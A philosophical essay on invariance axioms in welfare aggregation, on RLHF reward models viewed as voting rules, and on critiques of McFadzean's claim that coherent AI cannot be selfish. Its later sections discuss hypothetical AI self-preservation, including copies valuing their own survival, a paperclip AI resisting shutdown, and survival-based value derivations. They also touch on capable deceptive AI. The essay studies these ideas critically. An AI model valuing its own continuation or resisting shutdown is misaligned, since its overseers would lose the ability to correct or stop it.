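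*Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) explains that the same conclusion follows if differences in each person's utility are meaningful but can't be compared between people. VNM utilities are like this, so measuring risk preferences doesn't avoid the problem. Harsanyi's theorem avoids a dictator because it considers one set of preferences at a time and allows the weights to change when the preferences do.

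The proof first shows that the group must follow a weighted sum wherever the weighted sums differ. Suppose Alice gains 5 from X over Y, Bob loses 3, and the weights, a for Alice and b for Bob, favour X. Then 5a is greater than 3b. Multiplying Bob's scale by 1,000 must not change the ranking, so 5a must be at least 3,000b. This holds for any multiplier, so b is zero and Alice is a dictator. If the weights favour Y, the same reasoning makes Bob the dictator.

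We get the sum if one unit of utility means the same for everyone but each person's zero is arbitrary. The ranking must then stay the same when we add a different constant to each person's utilities and multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number. For rankings that depend only on utilities, d'Aspremont and Gevers proved in 1977 that the sum is the only rule that also satisfies weak Pareto and anonymity, which requires the ranking to ignore who is who. Their proof uses an argument from the mathematician John Milnor, which works as follows for X and Y.

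1. Take 1 from each person in X. This gives (9, 1), which has the same total as Y.
2. By anonymity, (9, 1) is exactly as good as (1, 9).
3. To compare (1, 9) with (5, 5), move the zeros by subtracting 1 from both of Alice's numbers and 5 from both of Bob's. This gives (0, 4) and (4, 0), which are equally good by anonymity.
4. So (9, 1) is exactly as good as Y. By weak Pareto, X is better than (9, 1), so it is better than Y.

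Someone who gives priority to the worse off will object to the third step. They prefer (5, 5) because Alice is worse off in (1, 9) than anyone is in (5, 5), and the third step discards that fact. If they think we can compare how well off people are, they have no reason to accept the axiom that permits this step.

Now suppose we can tell who is better off but not by how much. The ranking must then survive any increasing function that we apply to everyone's utilities alike. This leads towards leximin, which prefers the option whose worst-off person is better off, and settles ties by comparing the second worst-off, and so on. D’Aspremont and Gevers derive leximin for groups of more than two people by adding four conditions:

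- The group satisfies Strong Pareto, so it prefers an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody.
- People who are equally well off under both options don't affect the ranking (separability).
- For any two people, there is some conflict of interest between them that leaves the group indifferent.
- In at least one conflict between a better-off and a worse-off person, the group doesn't side with the better-off one (minimal equity).

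Minimal equity requires the group to favour the worse-off person in at least one case, which rules out giving absolute priority to the best-off. Suppose that in this case the worse-off person would have 2 instead of 1, and the better-off person 3 instead of 4. Under the invariance axiom, the group's choice must stay the same when an increasing function turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 1, 1.01, 3 and 1,000. The group must therefore also accept a gain of 0.01 for the worse-off person when the other loses 997. Plenty of people would sometimes favour the worse-off person, but few would do so however much the other person lost, and it is the invariance axiom that takes them from the first position to the second.

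Finally, suppose each person has a meaningful zero but an arbitrary unit, as in our first example. If all utilities are positive, the product is the only rule that satisfies continuity, Strong Pareto and anonymity and keeps the same ranking when we multiply each person's utilities by a different positive number. This follows from a version of the theorem about sums. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten adds the same constant to the logarithm of each one, so the group must add up logarithms, which gives the same ranking as multiplying the original numbers. John Nash proposed this rule for bargaining in 1950, with the zero set at what each person gets if there is no deal.

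The product doesn't depend on anyone's unit, but it does depend on the zero. If Bob would be 10 units worse off without a deal than we first thought, his numbers rise to 12 and 15, and maximizing the product now selects X, which is worse for him. That may be a good prediction of how a desperate person bargains, but if the aim is fairness, being worse off without a deal is an odd reason to give him less.

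We could instead set each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1, then add the scores. With only X and Y available, each option scores 1. If we add an option worth 0 to both people, Y wins by 1.5 to 1.4. If the extra option is instead worth 0 to Alice and −5 to Bob, X wins by 1.7 to 1.5. Arrow criticized the method because an option nobody would choose can decide the result.

Nebel's *Welfare Reflections* studies the opposite kind of condition, which requires the ranking to reverse after certain changes, such as switching the sign of every utility. In our example, the sum's ranking reverses, favouring X by 12 to 10 before the switch and Y by −10 to −12 after it. The minimum favours Y both times, so anyone who finds this condition compelling has a reason to reject leximin.

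### Changing the unit and changing people's lives

All these invariance axioms have the ambiguity described earlier, because they treat a change in how welfare is described, such as a new unit, like a real change in people's welfare. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) gives an example with a threshold, like the decent minimum in our earlier case. A group adds up welfare unless someone falls below 30, and then it prioritizes the worst-off.

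| Situation | Option X | Option Y | What the rule should favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lives, original unit | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | X, by total welfare |
| Everyone's welfare halves, original unit | (20, 35) | (25, 25) | Y, because people are below 30 |
| Everyone's welfare halves, unit also halves | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | Y, because only the unit has changed |

The numbers in the first and last rows are the same, so binary independence requires the same ranking, even though the lives in the last row are only half as good. Morreau and Weymark accept that changing only the unit should not change the ranking. They attribute the problem to combining that requirement with binary independence, which treats equal numbers as equal welfare even when the unit has changed. They therefore make the scale part of the rule's input and apply binary independence only within a single scale.

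Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, objects that this gives a different rule for every scale. He would rather attach units to the numbers, as physicists do. A threshold of 30 utils is then also a threshold of 60 half-utils, so the same rule works on both scales.

He compares this with trees that start at one metre and double in height every year. If one gardener grows one tree for a year and another for two, their average height is 3 metres. A second gardener who grows two trees for 21 months each gets a higher average, about 3.4 metres. If all these periods were twelve times as long, the first gardener's trees would have the higher average. The ranking reverses because the trees grow for longer, and it would reverse whether we measured the time in years or months. So a formula can respond to a real change in duration without requiring a natural unit of time.

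Some people care about such changes. Nebel cites the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's account of the strikes in France in May 1968, which ended with the same percentage pay rise for everyone. Labourers on £80 a month got £10 more and executives on £800 got £100 more, and radicals felt cheated because the gap had grown. Someone who takes a similar view of welfare has to think that multiplying everyone's welfare by the same number can matter.

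### When nobody can measure the difference

Nebel criticizes a book by the legal scholar Matthew Adler, who defends invariance to a common change of unit. Adler considers two sets of numbers that match on who is better off, on the ratios between people's welfare levels, and on the ratios between their gains, and asks, "What additional well-being information can there be?" Nebel answers that when everyone's welfare really doubles, their welfare levels and the differences between them change, even though the ratios stay the same.

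This is a good answer when people share a scale, because we can compare their new lives with a fixed example of a good life. It is less convincing when each person has a separate scale. If nobody can compare Bob's gains with Alice's, no evidence could show whether Bob has ten times as much at stake or whether we have multiplied his numbers by ten. Arrow held that our value judgments can't distinguish between states we can't tell apart empirically. On this view, unmeasurable differences should not guide a choice, because nobody could tell whether the choice had responded to them correctly. This is the best defence of invariance to changing each person's unit separately. It doesn't mention the product, so a person could accept it before knowing which rule it supports.

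A utilitarian will reply that we can make some comparisons between people. Someone who loses a leg loses more than someone who stubs a toe, even if we can't say how many times more. Arrow himself discussed judgments about whether it is better to be yourself in one situation or someone else in another. Even if we knew nothing about Bob's unit, the ranking of X and Y wouldn't have to be the same for every possible unit. We could assign probabilities to different units, or leave X and Y unranked, which the theorems forbid by requiring completeness. The product is therefore only one way to respond to missing information, and the utilitarian has no independent reason to choose it.

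D'Aspremont and Gevers write that our ethical intuitions hardly help us judge invariance axioms directly, so they judge each axiom by the rankings it produces in combination with others. This is a sensible way to find out what an axiom commits us to. But someone who accepts scale invariance because she likes multiplying people's utilities can't then use it to persuade a utilitarian to multiply them instead of adding them.

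### What training data reveal about reward

AI developers face the same measurement problem when they infer what people want from their choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to give each answer a number that fits these comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual version, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer z is

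1 / (1 + e^(−[r(y) − r(z)])),

where r(y) is the reward for y. Only the difference in reward matters, so adding 5 to the reward for every answer to a question leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The data therefore don't determine a zero, and we can't multiply people's rewards together until someone chooses one.

The unit is also hard to interpret. Suppose we fit separate models for Alice and Bob. Alice chooses y over z 73% of the time and Bob chooses z over y 99% of the time, so the fitted reward differences are about 1 and 4.6. If we add their rewards, Bob's view counts more than four times as much. Bob may care more about the choice, or he may answer more consistently.

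In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) address the similar problem of combining the aims of several people who each have a reward function for the same environment. Even perfect observation of a person's behavior can't distinguish a reward function from the same function multiplied by a positive number with a constant added. They conclude that a good method should be invariant to such changes for each person separately, and their results depend on this axiom.

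Alamdari and colleagues replace each person's rewards with her ranking of policies. A policy determines how often an AI takes each action in each state, so we can treat all possible policies as points in a geometric shape. A person's score for a policy is the fraction of the shape's volume made up of policies she likes no more than that one. This fraction stays the same if we rescale her rewards. They prove that there is always a policy that scores at least 1/e, or about 37%, for everyone, and they give a method for finding the policy that makes the lowest score as high as possible.

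Alamdari and colleagues tested this in a simulation where an AI monitors five warehouses for five people, each of whom cares about a different one. The people's penalties for an incident could differ in scale by up to a factor of 20. An AI that maximized the sum of rewards almost ignored one person. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well, was 0.44 for the sum and 0.02 for the new method. But they calculated the index after rescaling everyone's results to run from 0 to 1, so the measure already assumes that the original scales don't matter. If one person really would suffer 20 times as much from an incident, protecting her warehouse first might be right.

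Their method isn't a dictatorship, so by Arrow's theorem it must violate one of the other conditions. It violates binary independence, because a person's score for a policy depends on all the other policies. This also makes the method sensitive to how we list the actions, so it fails the redescription test for actions, although it passes for units of reward. Suppose a robot waters either Alice's garden or Bob's each day, and each of them cares only about their own. The fairest policy by this method waters each garden half the time. If a programmer then lists watering Bob's garden with the left hose and with the right hose as separate actions, policies that favour Bob take up more of the volume, even though nobody cares which hose the robot uses. The policy that gives both people the same score now waters Alice's garden only 29% of the time.

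### Voting rules inside reward models

Developers usually combine everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward model to them. Halpern and colleagues explain that if there is enough data and the model can give each answer any reward, this amounts to a voting rule that ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

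Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. With only these two answers, A gets the higher reward. We then add C, a slightly worse paraphrase of B. The 60% rank the answers A, B, C and the rest rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with the other answers, but B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. B now gets the highest reward, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Researchers have proposed robustness to near-duplicates as an axiom, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) reports that one way of reweighting the comparisons satisfies it. Many developers instead replace people's judgments on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before training. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority vote and puts A first.

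Neither Borda nor majority voting is a reliable guide to fairness. In an example adapted from d'Aspremont and Gevers, three selfish people divide a cake. The first person gets 10%, 20% or 30%, and the other two share the rest equally. Both rules recommend giving the first person only 10%, because the other two outvote her.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study reward models that score each answer by a weighted sum of its numerical features, so the rewards can't be set independently for each answer. They test training methods against two axioms. The Pareto axiom requires the model to rank one answer above another if everyone does. Majority consistency requires the model to agree with the majority on every pair of answers if some weighting of the features would do so. Ge and colleagues prove that a broad class of standard training methods,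 including Bradley-Terry, can violate both axioms, even when everyone's complete rankings are available.

An example adapted from Hollender and Kraiczy shows how a model can violate even a unanimous preference. Answers a, b and c have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). The only person we ask gives the features weights of 0.1 and 1, so the answers are worth 0.1, 0 and 0.009 to her, and she prefers c to b. Suppose the squares of the model's weights must add up to 1. Separating a from the other two reduces the training error much more than correctly fitting the tiny difference between b and c. Training therefore puts almost all the weight on the first feature, so the model ranks c below b. When many people disagree, training has a similar effect even without an explicit limit on the weights, because someone will disagree with any large difference in reward.

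Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles as the voters, so if the Pareto axiom fails, an answer could be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward. The failure comes from restricting the reward function, since Ge and colleagues report an earlier proof that Bradley-Terry satisfies the axiom without that restriction. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the axiom can still fail for somewhat more flexible models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks. They also show that linear models can satisfy it under suitable assumptions if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the differences are equally large, but majority consistency can fail even then.

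Ge and colleagues instead adapt the Copeland rule to linear rewards. They prove that no linear rule based only on majority preferences satisfies the Pareto axiom, so they impose that axiom as an extra constraint. The resulting rule satisfies both axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that violates them less often than linear Bradley-Terry does on artificial and real data.

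Almost everyone can accept the Pareto axiom as a design requirement, except perhaps when people are unanimous because of a shared mistake. Majority consistency is more controversial because it ignores how much people care. Suppose 51 people slightly prefer an answer that contains a joke, and 49 find the joke humiliating. Majority consistency requires the answer with the joke to get the higher reward. A record of which answer each person picked doesn't show how strongly they felt, but the developers could have measured this, at least roughly, by asking people how much they minded. This weakens any defense of majority consistency based on the idea that unmeasurable differences shouldn't guide the choice.

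## From invariance under relabelling to the claim that AI cannot be selfish

Giving Bob a new name clearly doesn't change what he has at stake, though people can disagree about whether rescaling his utilities does. So it seems safe to require that an agent's values stay the same when we relabel the things in its world. McFadzean (2025) uses a requirement like this in *Representation Invariance and Anti-Egoism* to argue that an AI that understands itself well enough can't coherently be selfish. The paper lists ChatGPT 5.2 as co-author and is part of a framework called Axionic Agency. *Axionic Agency Research*, an archive of AI-written study notes on the framework, sets out the definitions and proof.

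The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes psychological egoism, the claim that each person ultimately aims only at her own welfare, from rational egoism, the claim that an action is rational if and only if it maximizes one's self-interest. McFadzean criticizes a kind of value rather than either of these claims. He uses "egoist" to mean an agent that values its own continuation for its own sake. A delivery robot that avoids collisions so that it can finish its round isn't an egoist in this sense. He thinks egoism is ill-posed, like a law of physics whose predictions depend on where we put the zero on a map. He doesn't call it immoral.

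### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a company runs two copies of an assistant, a and b, and will delete one of them. An egoistic copy evaluates each possible history h by

V(h) = 1 if I survive in h, and V(h) = 0 otherwise.

"I" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it, like "here" or "now". A history in which a survives is worth 1 if "I" refers to a and 0 if "I" refers to b. McFadzean holds that no physical fact differs between these cases, so an agent that values them differently is responding to its own labels.

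He defines a model-preserving relabelling π as a one-to-one reassignment of the entities in the agent's model that leaves every prediction the same, except those that use indexicals. A valuation is representation-invariant if V(h) = V(π·h) for every history h and every such π, where π·h is the relabelled history. The crucial premise, the Semantic Coherence Postulate, is that if two descriptions of the world differ only by a model-preserving relabelling and make identical predictions, a reflectively coherent agent must not value them differently solely because of the relabelling.

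The theorem, which has a short proof, applies when only an indexical distinguishes a from b in the model and swapping them preserves the model.

1. Let π swap a and b, and let h be a history in which a survives and b doesn't.
2. The egoist uses "me" for a, so V(h) = 1.
3. In π·h, b survives and a doesn't. The egoist still favours a, so V(π·h) = 0.
4. The valuation has changed under a model-preserving relabelling, so it violates the postulate.

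McFadzean gives three options to an agent that discovers this problem. It can keep favouring one copy for no reason, choose at random which copy counts as "me", or remove "me" from its values. He argues that only the third makes the agent more coherent.

He is careful to say that the result doesn't require an agent to care equally about everyone and provides no rule for adding up different people's interests. *From Parfit to Invariance*, which summarizes McFadzean's announcement of the paper, gives the example of an AI that cares only about paperclips. It satisfies the requirement as long as it doesn't mind which copy makes them. But that AI could still resist shutdown to make more paperclips, so even a sound proof wouldn't resolve the main worry about shutdown.

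### What moves when we relabel

An invariance requirement can apply to redescribing the same facts or to changing the facts, and the proof treats one as the other. We can see where this happens by tracking the word "me" separately from the names of the copies.

| Description | "Me" refers to | Survivor | Value to the egoist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | a | a | 1 |
| Swap the names everywhere, including for "me" | b | b | 1 |
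| Swap the copies' fates but leave "me" on a | a | b | 0 |
| Leave their fates alone but move "me" to b | b | a | 0 |

In the second row, we only rename the copies, calling the first "b" and the second "a" throughout. The agent still survives, and its valuation doesn't change. The third row is the step in the proof, where the copy that calls itself "me" lived before the swap and is deleted after it. The fourth row describes the same situation as the third with the names exchanged.

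We can put this in a formula by letting the valuation depend on both the history and the individual doing the valuing. Let V(h, i) be 1 if individual i survives in history h, and 0 otherwise. Then for every relabelling,

V(π·h, π(i)) = V(h, i).

So the egoist's valuation is invariant when we relabel everything, including i. It changes only when we apply π to the history and not to i. McFadzean's notation doesn't include i, so it can't express this difference.

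The comparison with physics has the same gap. We can measure an ambulance's position from any point on the map, and the laws of motion will be the same. The distance between the ambulance and an injured man also stays the same, because moving the map's zero changes both of their coordinates by the same amount. The man can want that distance to shrink without making a mistake about coordinates. If we change only the ambulance's coordinates, we are describing an ambulance in a different place.

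### Wanting to be the survivor

McFadzean could reply that the third row doesn't describe a different world. If the copies are alike, one assistant survives and one doesn't in both cases, and there is nothing more to care about. The philosopher David Lewis answered an earlier version of this reply, which wasn't about AI.

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, perhaps because each sees every part of the world equally well and so can't tell where he is seeing it from. If one of them found out, he would learn something, even though he already knew every fact about the world. Lewis concludes that some beliefs locate the believer within the world as well as representing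 what it is like.

Lewis argues that the same is true of desires. Suppose both gods want their world to be exactly as it is. If one of them also wanted to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want something more, but he wouldn't want the world to be any different. Lewis calls this a desire *de se*, meaning "about oneself". Its object is a property the god wants to have, such as living on the tallest mountain.

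Another of Lewis's cases is even closer to the two assistants. Rudolf Lingens, a character Lewis borrows from the philosopher John Perry, has lost his memory and is stuck in the Stanford library. In some possible worlds, several people who fit everything Lingens knows about himself are lost in libraries, and only some of them get out. Lingens wants to be one of those who get out, though he neither likes nor dislikes such a world as a whole. In the same way, an egoistic assistant can want to be the survivor in a history that has only one.

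Lewis also considers philosophers who think that swapping two individuals produces a different world, even if it looks exactly the same. He points out that this doesn't help the gods, because a god could know which of the two worlds was his and still not know which mountain he was on. So the egoist only needs to care about her place in the world, and doesn't need to claim that swapping the copies changes it.

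Such attitudes also seem to explain behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes two hikers, John and David, who both believe that a bear is attacking John. John curls into a ball and David runs for help. They agree on all the relevant facts, but only John believes that the bear is attacking *him*.

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, argue that we can explain some actions without indexical attitudes. But McFadzean needs the stronger conclusion that an agent with such attitudes is incoherent, and that wouldn't follow even if an agent could act without them.

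The requirement would also rule out much more than selfishness. Lewis expected to sit by the fire after his last day of graduate admissions work and think, "Thank goodness that's over!" He would be pleased that the work was now in the past, not that it took place on certain dates, which he had known while he was still doing it. If "me" can't matter because it is an indexical, "now" can't either, and relief would be as incoherent as egoism.

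### Identical copies with different fates

The proof also conflicts with the theorem's own conditions. The theorem requires that only an indexical distinguish a from b, but the proof uses a history in which a survives and b doesn't, and "survives" isn't an indexical. If the model includes that history, the copies are distinguishable and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Suppose instead that the copies are alike only up to the moment of deletion, with a running on the left-hand server and b on the right-hand one. An engineer in the room could tell which server had stopped running its copy. Swapping the copies' fates would therefore change the prediction about which server stops, so the swap isn't a model-preserving relabelling.

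The remaining possibility is a world so symmetrical that no description picks out either copy before the deletion. In that world, the agent can't know which copy it is. If it considers both equally likely, the expected value of the original history is

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2,

and the swapped history is worth 1/2 for the same reason. The two histories get equal values, as the postulate requires, and the agent is still selfish. It values a history in which both copies survive at 1 and one in which neither does at 0, and it needn't care about anybody else. McFadzean's second option, choosing at random which copy counts as "me", looks similar, but an agent that is uncertain which copy it is doesn't have to choose anything. If it later finds out that it is a, it can value a's survival at 1 without having made a mistake earlier.

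### Six ways to define "me"

A defender of egoism might try to say more about what "me" refers to. The follow-up paper, McFadzean's *Against the Recovery of Egoism* (2025), replies to six such attempts.

| Proposal | McFadzean's reply |
|---|---|
| "Me" is whatever continues the same causal process. | If the process splits into two branches, both continue it. |
| "Me" is the original, not a copy. | Models that make the same predictions can disagree about which instance came first. |
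| "Me" is whatever is located here. | Location depends on a choice of coordinates. |
| Instances count for more if they run longer or on more hardware. | This shares value among instances, so no single "me" remains. |
| "Me" is whatever runs on this physical hardware. | Several instances might share the hardware, or the agent might discover others it didn't know about. |
| Copying is too unusual to matter. | A coherent agent must allow for any case that has some chance of occurring. |

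The reply about causal processes is the strongest. It builds on the philosopher Derek Parfit's work on personal identity, which *From Parfit to Invariance* presents as McFadzean's starting point. Parfit argued that one person's psychology could in principle continue in two later people, and that it would then be hard to say which of them she was. An AI might face this situation, since its developers can copy it. If it wants "my future self" to survive and is about to become two programs, it has to decide what "my future self" refers to.

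But the agent can answer this question without giving up its selfishness. It could care about both branches before it splits, and each branch could care about itself afterwards. McFadzean regards any view that shares value among several instances as a concession. That is right if egoism means valuing exactly one individual, but an AI that would sacrifice everyone else to protect its own two successors is still very selfish in the ordinary sense.

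His reply to the sixth proposal is less persuasive. An agent should handle unlikely cases, but a rule for ties is enough for that. "The fastest runner wins" is still meaningful even though two runners might finish together. The same standard would also count against goals that McFadzean wants to allow. A robot whose goal is to protect a particular painting might learn that there are two paintings that no test can tell apart. It would then have to decide which to protect, or whether to protect both, but nobody would conclude that its goal had been incoherent all along.

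### Where selfish values come from

A better argument against selfishness starts from what a selfish agent would want to change about itself. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai describes three ways to design a selfish agent. The first agent values only what it perceives, for example by maximizing a signal it receives. The second has fixed values that contain a detailed description of the agent. The third begins by caring about everybody and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

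Dai uses a problem called counterfactual mugging to argue that the first and third designs would want to change themselves. Suppose someone who reliably predicts choices will toss a coin. If it lands tails, she will ask you for $100. If it lands heads, she will pay you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have handed over the $100 on tails. Before the toss, being someone who would pay has an expected value of 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, an agent that no longer cares about the other outcome will keep its money. Before the toss, it would therefore have wanted to change itself into an agent that pays.

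A commenter on Dai's post gives a simpler example in which an agent is about to be copied. One copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the agent is equally likely to end up as either copy. The first option gives it an average of 1/2 unit and the second gives it 1, so it prefers that the copy choose the second. But if that copy cares only about its own pleasure, it will choose the first.

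The egoist can recognize this conflict without first agreeing that "me" is meaningless, because the loss counts as a loss by her own values. The example succeeds here where McFadzean's theorem doesn't. But its conclusion is weaker, because it gives the agent a reason to make its copies care about each other but no reason to make them care about strangers. An egoist who could commit herself in advance, like Claire with her lottery tickets, could instead keep her values and bind the chooser to the generous option.

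Dai's second design doesn't have this problem, because its values stay fixed. It also avoids McFadzean's theorem if its description of itself contains no indexicals. An AI could value the survival of whatever system matches a complete record of its code and history. If two systems matched, it would value both. In practice, it would behave very much like an egoist.

Dai doesn't think people work this way, since we aren't born with detailed descriptions of ourselves in our brains. Another commenter suggests that an agent doesn't need a description, because it can point to itself. A computer's memory might contain a number giving the location of some data in a file. The number means something different on another machine with other files, but it still leads to the same data if we carry the whole computer into the next room. A selfish goal could work like this too, and it wouldn't be a fault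 that its meaning depends on which machine contains it.

Dai finds the human case harder than the design of an AI. Someone who realizes that her observations made her values selfish could freeze them as they are. She could also decide that the changes were mistakes and return to the values she had before any of them, in which case she would no longer be selfish. Dai doesn't conclude which she should do, and nothing in the structure of her preferences seems to determine the answer.

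### What the egoist has reason to accept

The opponent test should use an egoist who understands Lewis's distinction. If the Semantic Coherence Postulate covers only relabellings that move "me" along with everything else, she can accept it and remain an egoist, because her values already satisfy it. If it also covers swaps that leave "me" where it was, accepting it means granting that it makes no difference to her whether she is the copy that survives. She denies this and has no independent reason to accept the postulate, so the argument begs the question against her. The redescription test gives the same result, because her valuation stays the same under every change that is only a change of labels.

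McFadzean partly anticipates this kind of standoff. In *The Axionic Commitments* (2025), he lists the framework's presuppositions and writes that rejecting one "does not refute the framework" but puts the objector outside its domain. This is a fair way to present a conditional result. But an AI could also fall outside the domain, and then the theorem would be no evidence of what it values. The follow-up paper accepts that someone might hear the argument and keep acting selfishly, but replies that the framework describes coherent agency, not all possible behaviour. So the argument also fails the bridge test as a prediction about real systems.

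The requirement makes more sense as a design target. *Key Concepts*, a glossary of the framework, rightly lists representation invariance and the absence of a privileged self-pointer as separate properties that an agent's core should have, since the first doesn't imply the second. A developer may well want both, because she has no reason to want either copy of her assistant to fight for its own survival. She would then have to find out how to train an assistant to have the second.

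Even as a target, a ban on indexicals would remove too much. *From Parfit to Invariance* concludes that an AI's values need an external anchor, such as an operator or a cryptographic key. But "my operator" is also indexical. Suppose thousands of copies of an assistant work for different people, and each should keep its own user's secrets. Two copies could agree on every fact about who had told which copy what and still need to behave differently, like the two hikers. If the relabelling argument showed that an AI can't coherently favour itself, it would also show that an AI can't coherently be loyal to its own user, so the argument fails the mirror test. A defender could replace "my user" with "the person who holds key 4417", but a selfish AI could likewise replace "me" with its serial number.

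The wider project also claims that coherent agents must not harm each other. According to *Axionic Agency*, a set of notes on McFadzean's series of posts, no agent may reduce another's options without its consent, because an agent that claims "only my futures are authored" denies agency to other systems built in the same way and so undermines its idea of its own agency. *The Axionic Injunction* (McFadzean, 2025) presents a related rule as a consequence of the framework's commitments, not as an extra ethical axiom. But an egoist can accept that other agents make choices about their futures and still care less about how those futures turn out. The paperclip-maker is an even clearer case, because it satisfies the ban on egoism but would still take away everyone's options to get more metal.

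### Moral symmetries and the choice of a group

James Diacoumis's "moral gauge theory" of 2025 also borrows from physics the idea of a gauge symmetry, a change in the description that has no observable effect. For example, adding five volts at every point in a circuit leaves the currents unchanged, because they depend only on differences in voltage. Moral judgments, on this theory, should likewise stay the same under certain transformations. These transformations make up a symmetry group, and Diacoumis concedes that nobody knows what the group is for morality.

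That is a large concession, because the conclusions depend mostly on which group is chosen. Suppose Ana promised to drive Ben to the hospital and drove a stranger there instead. If the group contains only paraphrases, our judgment of Ana mustn't depend on the wording, and almost everybody can agree to that. If it contains every exchange of one person for another, including exchanges that ignore who promised what, Ben has no special claim on Ana. If it also contains exchanges of people for animals, a dog has as strong a claim as Ben. Someone who thinks promises matter will therefore reject the second group, so anyone who wants to use it against her has to first show that promises don't matter.

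Physicists can test a proposed symmetry by experiment. If adding five volts at every point in a circuit changed the currents, they would drop the symmetry. In ethics, we would have to check a proposed symmetry group against our judgments about cases like Ana's. As with invariance to scale, if we accept a symmetry because of those judgments, it can't independently support them.

### From five axioms to survival

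A derivation that appeared online in 2026 is meant to produce an AI's whole system of values in 568 steps. It starts from five axioms: something exists, each thing is what it is, something perceives what exists, nothing can both be and not be in the same respect, and whatever exists acts according to its nature. The axioms are supposed to be undeniable because anyone who denies one has to rely on it. For example, a person who denies that anything exists has to exist to do so.

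Suppose we grant all five. The first important step is the claim that a conscious being faces a fundamental alternative between actions that sustain its existence and actions that don't. The author considers this step the most vulnerable. Read literally, the claim is harmless, because we can sort all actions this way. But we can also sort them into actions that increase the number of red objects in the world and actions that don't, and nobody thinks this makes red objects valuable.

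The derivation continues with the claims that actions have stakes only for a being that could cease to exist, and that such a being must evaluate its options. It then defines value as whatever sustains the being's functional identity. This definition makes survival the standard of value, and none of the five axioms supports it. A mother who runs into a burning house to save her child could die, has a choice, and evaluates her options, but she values her child's life above her own. She can reject the definition without relying on it, so it isn't undeniable in the way the axioms are meant to be. Without it, the later rules about honesty, property and justice are unsupported.

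The derivation also concludes that an AI can't be both extremely capable and extremely misaligned, because sustained incoherence would damage its ability to model the world. This argument uses "coherence" in two senses. An agent needs consistent beliefs to model the world well, but it doesn't need to follow the derived rules. A fraudster has to know both what is true and what her victim believes, and she can know both without contradiction. The author acknowledges that the conclusion depends on defining ethics as precise modelling applied to action, but someone worried about capable, deceptive AI has no reason to accept that definition.

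Both this derivation and McFadzean's theorem are meant to show what a coherent agent must value. In one, value begins with what keeps the agent in existence, while in the other, an agent can't coherently value its own continuation for its own sake. If coherence alone settled the question, at most one of these results could be right. In each case, the conclusion comes from a further premise about the self.

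### What a successful argument would need

Some invariance arguments about values do work. Suppose a bank's AI system approves a loan for an applicant called Emily and refuses an otherwise identical application from someone called Lakisha. The bank wants to know who will repay, and a name doesn't affect that, so even a banker who cares only about profit can accept that changing the name shouldn't change the decision. This argument works because only the name changes, and the reason for ignoring it doesn't depend on already believing the system is unfair.

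Anyone arguing against selfishness would need a comparable reason. They would have to specify whether "me" moves with the labels and, if it doesn't, explain why an agent shouldn't care about the difference. The copying example comes closest to providing such a reason, since the agent does worse by its own values if it doesn't plan for its copies. A broader conclusion would require showing that a selfish agent also does worse by its own values when it ignores people who aren't its copies. That seems likely in some circumstances, such as when those people can retaliate, but then the agent has only an instrumental reason to consider them.

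To find out whether AI systems are selfish, researchers would still have to study the systems themselves. McFadzean's framework includes an "indexical swap" test for whether "me" has a privileged status in an agent's values. A researcher could tell a language model that one of two copies will be deleted and let it choose which. In some trials the model would be one of the copies, and in others it would be neither. If the model spared a copy more often when that copy was itself, and the copies were otherwise alike, this would be evidence of selfishness, whether or not the model was coherent.
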